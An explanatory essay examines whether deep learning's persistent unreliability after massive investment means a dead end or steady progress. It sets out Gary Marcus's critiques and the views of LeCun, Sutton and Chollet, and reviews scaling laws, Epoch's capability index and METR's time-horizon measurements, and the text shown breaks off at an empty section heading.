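# Does deep learning's unreliability, after heavy investment, show a dead end or steady progress?

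## What the argument claims and what its terms mean

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence by training neural networks on large amounts of data instead of writing the rules by hand. It became the leading method in the early 2010s, and is now used in chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, speech recognition and programs that predict protein structures. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the chips and data centres that train and run these systems, yet the systems still produce false statements, write faulty code and fail at simple tasks. Some critics conclude that the method is a dead end. Its defenders answer that progress has been steady, or that the chips, people and money would carry over to whatever method comes next.

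### The technology

A neural network is a very large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the correct one and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold patterns that no one programmed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, early layers in an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

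A programmer can read a hand-written rule and work out when it will fail, but the developers of a trained network often cannot explain its behaviour, predict a particular failure or show that it will not happen.

A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning model that learns to predict text. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then they train it further, partly on examples of the behaviour they want and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on hard problems.

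An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and taking in the results. A coding agent might read a bug report, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again. No person needs to look at the steps in between, which makes agents useful but also makes their mistakes more damaging.

Scaling means improving models by increasing computation, data and model size. Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, traces much of the enthusiasm for it to a 2020 paper from OpenAI. That paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error fell as a power law. In simplified form, the law is $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computation used in training and $\alpha$ is a small positive constant, so every tenfold increase in $C$ cuts $L$ by the same percentage.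 But $L$ measures how well a model predicts the next word, so the law doesn't directly forecast how often an agent will book the wrong flight. Developers also no longer rely only on bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to the later stages of training and to extra computation at the time of use.

### The premises

Written out, the argument from spending to failure looks like this:

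- **Spending.** Very large sums have gone into deep learning.
- **Record.** Deep-learning systems are still not dependable.
- **Timing.** With that much money behind it, a sound method would have produced dependable systems by now.
- **Conclusion.** Deep learning is a dead end.

A system is "dependable" if it is good enough at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, that people can rely on it without checking each result. Critics rarely state the full argument. Marcus comes close when he contrasts half a trillion dollars of investment with errors that have persisted since the first LLMs, but he doesn't state the premise about timing.

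The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of deep learning has to reject one of them. Nobody seriously disputes the spending. The record on reliability is harder to sum up, but a defender can accept it too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, failures such as invented facts became less likely during 2025, but mistakes remained common on complex tasks, and no combination of techniques gave the reliability that critical uses require. That report drew on evidence from before December 2025, which is old in this field. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to mid-2026 and still found only small overall gains in reliability.

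The remaining issue is how soon a sound method should have produced dependable systems. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether deep learning is a dead end, and assumes that a dead end would certainly leave systems undependable. If a sound method had an 80% chance of delivering by now, the disappointing record is five times as likely under a dead end as under a sound method, and the probability of a dead end rises from 50% to about 83%. If that chance was 20%, the same spending and failures raise the probability only to about 56%.

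The premise also assumes that the money went towards dependability. Much of it pays for running systems for customers, and much of the research may have aimed at higher average scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their actual success rate and broke fewer rules, but were hardly more consistent from one run to the next. The researchers suggest that developers deliberately trained for the qualities that improved. If so, progress has been slow partly because of what developers chose to work on, though no experiment has shown this.

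The word "now" in the argument matters because neural networks once looked hopeless too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on them, took up the idea as a student in Paris in the 1970s, when it had no practical use and most researchers had written it off. Kiến Thức's *Đám đông công nghệ đang tiến vào "ngõ cụt" AI*, a Vietnamese version of a January 2026 *New York Times* article, reports that about a decade later he and his colleagues at Bell Labs had networks reading handwriting on envelopes and cheques. Wide commercial use came only in the early 2010s. Dismissing neural networks in 1980 because they did not yet work would have been a mistake. The comparison with today is weaker than it looks, however, because the timing premise is about what a method does with heavy investment, and nobody had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on neural networks by 1980.

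Most current disputes about deep learning concern this premise. People disagree about how fast reliability is rising, whether small errors accumulate over long tasks and hide real gains, and how long earlier technologies took to become dependable. They also disagree about whether the remaining errors come from the method itself. A critic who could prove that they do would not need the timing premise or the spending figures, because no amount of money would fix those errors.

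### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system performs, and how bad its failures are.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts replies to an airline's refund requests and gets 90% of them right. It would be useful to a clerk who reviews every draft, as long as checking a draft takes less time than writing one. Without the clerk, the assistant's success rate would be the same, but ten in every hundred customers would get a wrong answer or a wrong sum, and nobody would know which ten. Rabanser and colleagues use the same figure to make this point. They also note that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

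The pattern of the failures matters as well as their number. If all ten involve group bookings, the airline can send group bookings to a person and automate the rest. It cannot do this if failures can turn up anywhere, and it cannot tell from an average score which situation it is in.

The clerk won't catch every error. People tend to trust automated systems without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias, and a clerk who has just read thirty good drafts may skim the thirty-first. So a system that is right nine times in ten is good enough only where someone actually checks its output.

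Tolerable error rates also differ widely between uses. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while a tool that suggests recipes can make errors far more often without harming anyone. Critics and defenders who agree on the facts can therefore make the record premise look true or false by choosing a demanding or a forgiving use. Anyone who says that a system is or isn't dependable has to name the task and the error rate.

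### Three meanings of "dead end"

People who call deep learning a dead end may mean that it will *stall*, that it will *fall short*, or that it is *crowding out* something better. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

A method stalls when it stops improving, which is the natural reading of the old slogan that deep learning is "hitting a wall". Higher scores from successive models on problems that could not have been in their training data count against this claim. But capability can improve while reliability does not, so evidence against a stall in reliability would have to show later models failing less often and less erratically over repeated runs of the same tasks. The small gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured over 24 months fit equally badly with a complete stall and with rapid progress towards dependable agents.

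A method falls short if it keeps improving but never reaches what matters. LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after serving as Meta's chief AI scientist, holds this view of LLMs. He grants that they are useful, but in *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*, TechSpot's report of a 2026 television interview, he says he does not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems" until developers base them on "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. LLM-based agents would refute him if they did unfamiliar work in many fields, with nobody checking each result, at error rates people accept from competent professionals, but better test scores cannot. Error rates that keep falling by a steady factor, with no sign of a floor, would be weaker evidence against his view. A claim that something will never happen is hard to test, so a critic who wants to be open to refutation has to name a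 task, an error rate and a date.

Crowding out is the loss that other methods suffer when one method takes the money, people and equipment. In 2019, before ChatGPT, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* reported fears of a "resource curse", in which deep learning drained effort from research that AI might need later. LeCun now complains of a herd effect in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for other approaches. The claim of crowding out is weaker if rival methods are well funded, or if chips and skills transfer easily from one method to another. AMI Labs raised about $1.03 billion in 2026, which shows that investors will fund an alternative, although the sum is tiny compared with what goes into LLMs. The claim also depends on a better method existing, which the argument from spending gives no reason to believe.

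Two compatible claims by Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, show how much these meanings differ. He told Axios that the field had become too focused on deep learning and was neglecting other ideas. He also predicted that deep learning alone could drive another 20 years of advances.

The argument from spending is best read as concluding that deep learning will not lead to dependable general capability, even if it keeps improving at some tasks. A permanent stall is one way that conclusion could prove true.

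### LLMs or all of deep learning

LeCun's "dead end" refers to LLMs, not to deep learning as a whole, so his claim is narrower than the headlines suggest. Brown University's (2026) report of his talk describes him as rejecting the LLM approach in favour of systems that learn from images, video, audio and scientific data. His preferred design, V-JEPA, is also a neural network, and it learns from video. He wants to keep deep learning but change what it predicts and what it learns from.

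Marcus made a broader objection in 2019, arguing that deep learning itself lacked common sense and that researchers would have to build background knowledge into their systems, probably with help from symbolic reasoning, which represents facts and rules explicitly. His more recent objection to "pure scaling" is narrower, because it allows for scaling as one ingredient among others.

So if V-JEPA or something like it became dependable, LeCun would be right about LLMs, but the claim that all deep learning is a dead end would be false. The failure of LLMs would not establish that wider claim. Dead-end claims can also concern different goals. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026) quotes him as calling LLMs a dead end for *superintelligence*, meaning intelligence beyond the human level. A system could fall well short of that and still be dependable enough to handle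 refunds alone.

### Whether the method works and whether investors profit

Critics who call deep learning a dead end often add that investors will lose their money. LeCun made both claims in the same interview, warning of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise prices or cut costs, and Marcus regularly makes both in the same article. Either claim could be true without the other. Marcus says that every company knows roughly the same recipe, so competition pushes prices down. That would hurt investors even if the recipe worked perfectly. And a method that never became dependable might still earn a good return from uses in which people check the output.

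In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) nearly separates the question of whether deep learning is a dead end from the question of whether it will repay investment. He accepts that the systems may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars. Someone who believes in deep learning could share that forecast about returns. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

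The fall in AI shares in November 2026 shows why claims about the market should be kept separate from claims about reliability, since none of the reported causes was a measurement of how often an AI system fails. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after a scandal, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO’s exit deepens sector sell-off* attributed the drop to his departure, worries about Nvidia financing its own customers, and fear of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections. Shares in AMD and Broadcom, which make competing AI chips, rose that day. Two weeks later, when Huang was back in his job, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) put Nvidia's loss of market value since its October peak at more than $2 trillion and named inflation as a further cause. Investors were also asking whether the spending would ever pay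 off.

Funding and technical progress affect each other. Unreliable products bring in less revenue, and a collapse in funding would mean fewer and smaller training runs. Progress might then slow for lack of money, and outsiders could mistake the slowdown for the method reaching its limit.

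## The case that deep learning is a dead end

Gary Marcus has been making this case since 2012. He is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He argues that neural networks handle new cases based on how closely they resemble training examples, so they will keep failing on unusual cases until developers combine them with something else. He doesn't think deep learning is useless, and he grants that the systems have improved immensely since 2012, but he thinks his claim still stands.

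### An experiment with even numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks to return whatever number he entered. The inputs and outputs were in binary, with one unit for each digit, so the number 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers. As Marcus (2018) recounts in *Deep Learning*, in tests they copied even numbers correctly, including some that were not in the training set, but got every odd number wrong. When the input was 15, the output was 14. Adding more units and more layers made no difference.

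In binary, every even number ends in 0, so during training the correct setting for the last output unit was always "off", and the network learned to keep it off. It therefore turned 15, which is 1111 in binary, into 1110, which is 14. The training examples fitted "copy the number" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" equally well. A person would choose the first rule without thinking, and Marcus argues that this is because people represent the number as a variable, a placeholder that any value can fill.

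The networks did well at what he calls *interpolation*, filling in answers between known examples, but failed at *extrapolation*, going beyond the range of those examples.

Today's chatbots can copy odd numbers, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about them. Their training text is full of odd numbers, and copying one doesn't require going beyond those examples. Marcus claims that the same weakness appears whenever a task goes beyond what the training examples cover.

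### Why he thinks more data would not be enough

In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus describes LLMs as extremely good approximations of how people use language, but adds that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". He compares a list of even numbers with the meaning of "even number". However long the list grows, it leaves out most even numbers, while anyone who knows the meaning can classify a number they have never seen.

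Ordinary software follows explicit rules. A program with the rule $x = y + 2$ gives the right $x$ for any $y$, even one nobody has tried. A word processor can copy a paragraph that did not exist when its programmers wrote the copy command. Marcus calls this manipulating symbols, and in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) he argues that it gives computers a principled way to extrapolate, because the rules apply whether or not a new case resembles known examples.

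He accepts that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for anything but deep learning, so his argument depends on how common unusual cases are in real life. One of his examples is a Tesla that was steering itself when it came to someone standing in the road with a stop sign. The sign was not in its usual place and hid part of the person's body. The software recognised neither of them, so the driver had to take over. Tesla could add pictures of people holding stop signs to its training data, but the next unusual scene would be different.

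A simple model, which is not Marcus's own, shows what this argument needs. Suppose a system handles every kind of situation in its training data and fails on all others, and suppose the $k$-th most common kind turns up with probability proportional to $k^{-a}$, where $a$ is greater than 1. After $n$ training examples, the share of new encounters that are of an unseen kind falls roughly as

$$n^{-(1 - 1/a)}.$$

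If $a$ is 2, common situations dominate, and ten times as much data cuts the failures by about 68%. If $a$ is 1.1, rare situations make up much of life, and ten times as much data cuts the failures by only about 19%. Failures never reach zero in either case, but they might fall far enough for many uses if $a$ is 2. If $a$ is 1.1, further data would soon become absurdly expensive. Nobody has measured $a$ for office work or driving in general. The model also assumes that nothing a network learns from one kind of situation helps with another, which defenders of deep learning dispute.

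The mechanism would also help explain why the failures are hard to predict. If an airline's assistant fails on requests unlike its training data, the airline can't tell which requests to send to a clerk without knowing what was in billions of examples and which kinds of similarity matter to the network. A request that seems ordinary to a clerk may be very different from anything in the training data.

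### The ten concerns of 2018

Marcus says he first warned of a wall in a 2012 article for *The New Yorker*, when deep learning was just taking off. He made the argument at length in the 2018 paper, which lists ten concerns. Five are mostly about what deep learning can do at all: its need for very large amounts of data, and its trouble with nested structure in language, open-ended inference, using existing knowledge, and telling causes from correlations. The other five are directly about reliability.

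The first of those is that skills transfer poorly. DeepMind built systems that learned Atari games from the screen, and one was credited in a video with discovering that the best way to win the brick-breaking game Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a later DeepMind system on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concludes that the system had no concept of a wall and had learned only moves that worked in one layout.

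A network can also answer most questions on a subject correctly and still be easy to fool. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen systems that answer questions about short passages. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, such as one about a made-up quarterback in a made-up championship, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Image systems have mistaken a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.

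Deep learning also depends on the world staying much as it was in the training data. Marcus cites Google Flu Trends as a warning. It estimated flu cases from people's searches and did well at first, but missed the peak of the 2013 season.

The last two concerns are that trained networks are hard to repair and hard to build into reliable larger systems. A network's millions of weights have no labels that would help a programmer trace a fault. Aircraft engineers can build a complex machine from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, but a trained network comes with no comparable guarantee, so the performance of any larger system that contains one is also in doubt.

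In the 2018 paper, Marcus also wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now routinely answer questions like that. Marcus could reply that they have since trained on so much text that the questions are no longer unusual, and he may be right. But if he classifies every success as interpolation only after seeing it, no success could refute him. For a fair test, someone has to decide which cases are unfamiliar before the system tries them.

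### "Hitting a wall" and the limits of scaling

By 2022 the main answer to Marcus was scaling, and his Nautilus essay is largely a reply to it. He objects that the scaling laws are based on how well models predict words, which is not the same as whether they understand anything. He also argues that the laws are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He cites research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he concludes from a Google paper that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

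That second finding has not held up as a general rule, because invented facts became less common in later models. Marcus's narrower claim, that the errors have not gone away, is stronger.

His evidence for symbols included the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition to build programs that play a dungeon game from 1987. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't memorise the map. A program built entirely on symbol manipulation beat the best deep-learning entry three to one. The result fits his explanation, although such a program depends a good deal on its programmers' knowledge of NetHack and would be no help in a different game.

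Marcus wants hybrids of neural networks and symbols, which other researchers call neurosymbolic systems. He has never proposed going back to symbols alone, which he says did poorly at recognising images and speech. His favourite examples of hybrids are AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Marcus on a different point that year. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he imagines a test of every reasoning problem a person might be given, on which GPT-2 scores 20% and GPT-3 scores 40%. Marcus accepted that each model was better than the last, so Alexander asked why the scores should stop rising before they reached the human level. The even-number experiment gives Marcus an answer in principle, because a system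 can keep improving within the range of its examples without improving outside it, but the experiment doesn't show where the improvement will stop.

Marcus reassessed the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He judged it "right on the money" but said he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions is not progress in all. That shifts his position from claiming that deep learning has stalled to claiming that it will fall short.

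Rising test scores do little to weaken the second claim, for reasons that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus gave in 2026. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* was their reply to an article in *Nature* which held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. By AGI they mean flexible competence across many tasks and settings, including new ones. They argue that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, and that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In one experiment, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident verdicts. Comparing only the ratings would miss this difference, which matters to anyone deciding when to trust a model without checking.

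### Why larger sums strengthen his inference

In a February 2025 article, Marcus described half a trillion dollars of investment in a "misguided premise". In an October lecture at the Royal Society in London, he called it "literally a trillion dollar bet". According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he told the audience that for a quarter of a century he had heard researchers promise to solve the problem next year with a little more data. "I think by now maybe we can see that that's not really the case," he said. This comes close to stating the premise about timing outright.

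When a small network fails, its developers can reasonably say that a larger one would succeed. That argument should persuade fewer people once the developers have paid for a network a thousand times larger and it fails in the same way. Marcus's example in the 2025 article was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2, but when Marcus tried it, it described a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Montana that never happened and could not label the parts of a bicycle.

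One critic went looking for these few errors, so they don't show how often Grok 3 failed or whether it failed less than Grok 2. The scaling law also implies that errors would persist. If the exponent $\alpha$ in $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$ is 0.05, roughly what the 2020 paper from OpenAI reported, then 15 times the computation cuts the prediction error by about 13%. Halving the error would take about a million times the computation, because $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$. Someone who fully believed the law would therefore have expected Grok 3 to be modestly better than Grok 2.

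This weakens the inference from the sums invested but supports Marcus's case in another way. If reliability improves as slowly as prediction error does, dependable systems might be possible in theory through scaling but too expensive for anyone to build.

Marcus granted in 2025 that letting a model reason for longer before it answers helps with some kinds of problems. But he noted that companies demonstrated this mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so produce huge amounts of verified training data. He doubted that it would help as much with open-ended work, which lacks such automatic checks.

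Marcus's conclusion is about this one approach, not AI in general. In January 2026 he told the South Korean business daily 아시아경제, in *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"*, that AGI is possible but will need new ideas as well as a closer union of neural networks and symbols. He compared the boom to the dot-com bubble, when investors were right about the technology but wrong about the timing.

### The post of November 2026

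Marcus published *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November 2026, as AI shares were falling. Most of it is about money. He had warned in August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. Three years later, he writes, prices are lower, competition is fiercer and profits "remain elusive", while the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.

The post offers less evidence on reliability. He says the systems are still poor at following instructions, and he points to companies that rehired people after making grand claims for AI. He also says nobody will be surprised if AI-written code turns out to have caused a large Microsoft outage, but that is a guess. He treats studies in which companies earned little from AI as support for his warning that LLMs are unreliable, but a company can also fail to profit from a reliable tool, for instance by using it badly.

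He concedes that high valuations lasted longer than he expected, but this reflects only on his judgment of the market. He also concedes that the systems may be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify the spending. This second concession matters more, because a method that disappoints its investors is not necessarily a dead end and could become reliable after they have lost their money.

### Critics who want something else

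Yann LeCun agrees with Marcus that LLMs will not lead to dependable general intelligence, though the two have quarrelled for years. When the "wall" essay came out, LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus now accuses him of changing his mind about LLMs and taking credit for other people's criticisms.

They also disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants explicit symbols and rules. LeCun would keep neural networks and change what they learn from, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching objects fall and people move. His V-JEPA model learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in outline, without filling in every pixel. He also argues that an LLM's small errors add up over a long answer. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus complained that an essay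 by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning seemed to reject hybrid systems at the start but accept them as a possible way forward by the end.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, disagrees with Marcus even more. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can show that they were wrong, and that they don't keep learning from experience while they work. He proposes instead an agent that learns continually from the results of its own actions. In his famous 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that exploit growing computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge built in by researchers. That argument implies that adding hand-written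 rules, as Marcus suggests, would be a mistake.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library for neural networks, holds a view closer to Marcus's. He wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech, and Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his 2018 paper. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles called ARC, each with its own hidden rule and only a few examples, so that memorised answers would help little. But he has been more willing than Marcus to credit a breakthrough. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the puzzles in December 2024, he said it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. Ndea, the company he co-founded in 2025, uses deep learning to guide a search for short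 programs that solve a problem, so he too expects neural networks to be part of the solution.

In *A Bear Case*, published on the LessWrong forum in March 2025, AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis predicts that LLMs will become more useful and keep scoring higher on tests, but that these gains will stop leading to general ability. He expects training on problems with checkable answers to improve models on those problems but help little with others. He expects general AI to come from another approach, probably in the 2030s. Large, lasting gains in reliability on work that computers can't check would be strong evidence against his forecast.

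The critics make the same prediction about today's LLMs for different reasons. If LeCun or Sutton is right, deep learning itself may be sound, and the mistake is in what the networks learn from. Only Marcus and Chollet attribute the problem to the limits of neural networks without explicit rules or programs, and both would still keep the networks.

### What other researchers think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 53% in North America. Only 19% came from companies, as van der Weij notes in *Teun van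 der Weij's Shortform*.

Many researchers evidently share Marcus's doubts about scaling, but the survey doesn't show that 76% of researchers consider deep learning a dead end. The question covered current approaches in general, not just LLMs, but it was only about scaling them up. A researcher could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a new kind of neural network to succeed, or while thinking that current designs needed one more idea. The question was also about AGI, which is harder to achieve than handling refunds without a clerk.

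The mix of respondents may also have affected the result. University researchers rarely have the computers to train the largest models and often work on alternatives to them, while company researchers know the newest systems better and have a financial stake in scaling. All of them answered before the agents of late 2025 and 2026 existed, so the 76% doesn't take those systems into account.

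## The case that progress is steady

Defenders of deep learning base much of their case on the models released since that survey. They argue that a method near its limit should improve less each year, and that gains on the best-known measures of capability have not slowed. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made this argument briefly in 2019, telling Axios that the data supported "continuing success" but that it was "impossible to tell how far that goes".

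The argument is aimed at the claim that deep learning has stalled, and has less force against the claim that it will fall short.

### Points on an index and doublings of task length

"Steady" progress can mean gaining a fixed amount every year or doubling at regular intervals. An account that starts with $100 and gains $100 a year holds $1,100 after ten years, while one that doubles every year holds $102,400.

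The two main measures of AI progress follow different patterns, but they can describe the same progress. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index on which the best models gain a similar number of points each year. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, which keeps doubling. When Epoch AI compares the two, it takes the logarithm of METR's figure, which turns regular doublings into a straight line. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of task length. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR has measured.

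Neither scale has units like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has such units, so none can show whether a new model is a big leap or a small step. The straight line is therefore equally compatible with a sceptic's view that the latest 14 points were worth less than the 14 before them and an enthusiast's view that they were worth more.

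### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so neither test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch combines dozens of tests by assuming that each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and that each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is then

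$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have taken several of the same tests, which lets Epoch estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

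GPT-4 scored about 126 points in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 167 in September 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the current frontier at 174, but it also lists GPT-4 at only 122, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Most of the rise came in the second half of the period. Epoch AI finds that the best score has climbed in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, that month. An estimate that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year. Models without this extra reasoning gained only about 6 points a year.

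A critic of pure scaling can use that last figure, because it suggests that the line might have been less than half as steep if developers had only kept enlarging the older kind of model. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because developers moved their effort to reasoning models once those did better. But figures that OpenAI published in autumn 2026 also support the critic. They measure how well its models predict text before any further training. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. They began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

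If the figures are right, the index rose smoothly because of a succession of different improvements, all within deep learning. That is evidence against the claim that researchers have run out of ways to improve the method, but it also means the index will keep rising steadily only if they keep finding new ones.

The index is too imprecise to show a brief slowdown. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of three points equals two or three months of progress at the current rate.

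### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve to them, which can be written as

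$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tests. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

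From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. METR (2026) then revised its tests, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are nearer four months. Over a year, a horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

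The pace of growth in time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tests, although the model was the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the estimated pace.

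Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 less impressive, since GPT-4 started with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, but it can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, roughly three and a half doublings outside the easy range.

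METR's tests then became too easy. METR (2026) described them in its February progress report as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. If the agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which doesn't show whether the trend continued, slowed or sped up beyond that point.

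*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Thane Ruthenis's prediction that gains would be concentrated on problems with checkable answers, although a single round of results can't show how fast models are improving at judgment.

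### Whether progress has sped up

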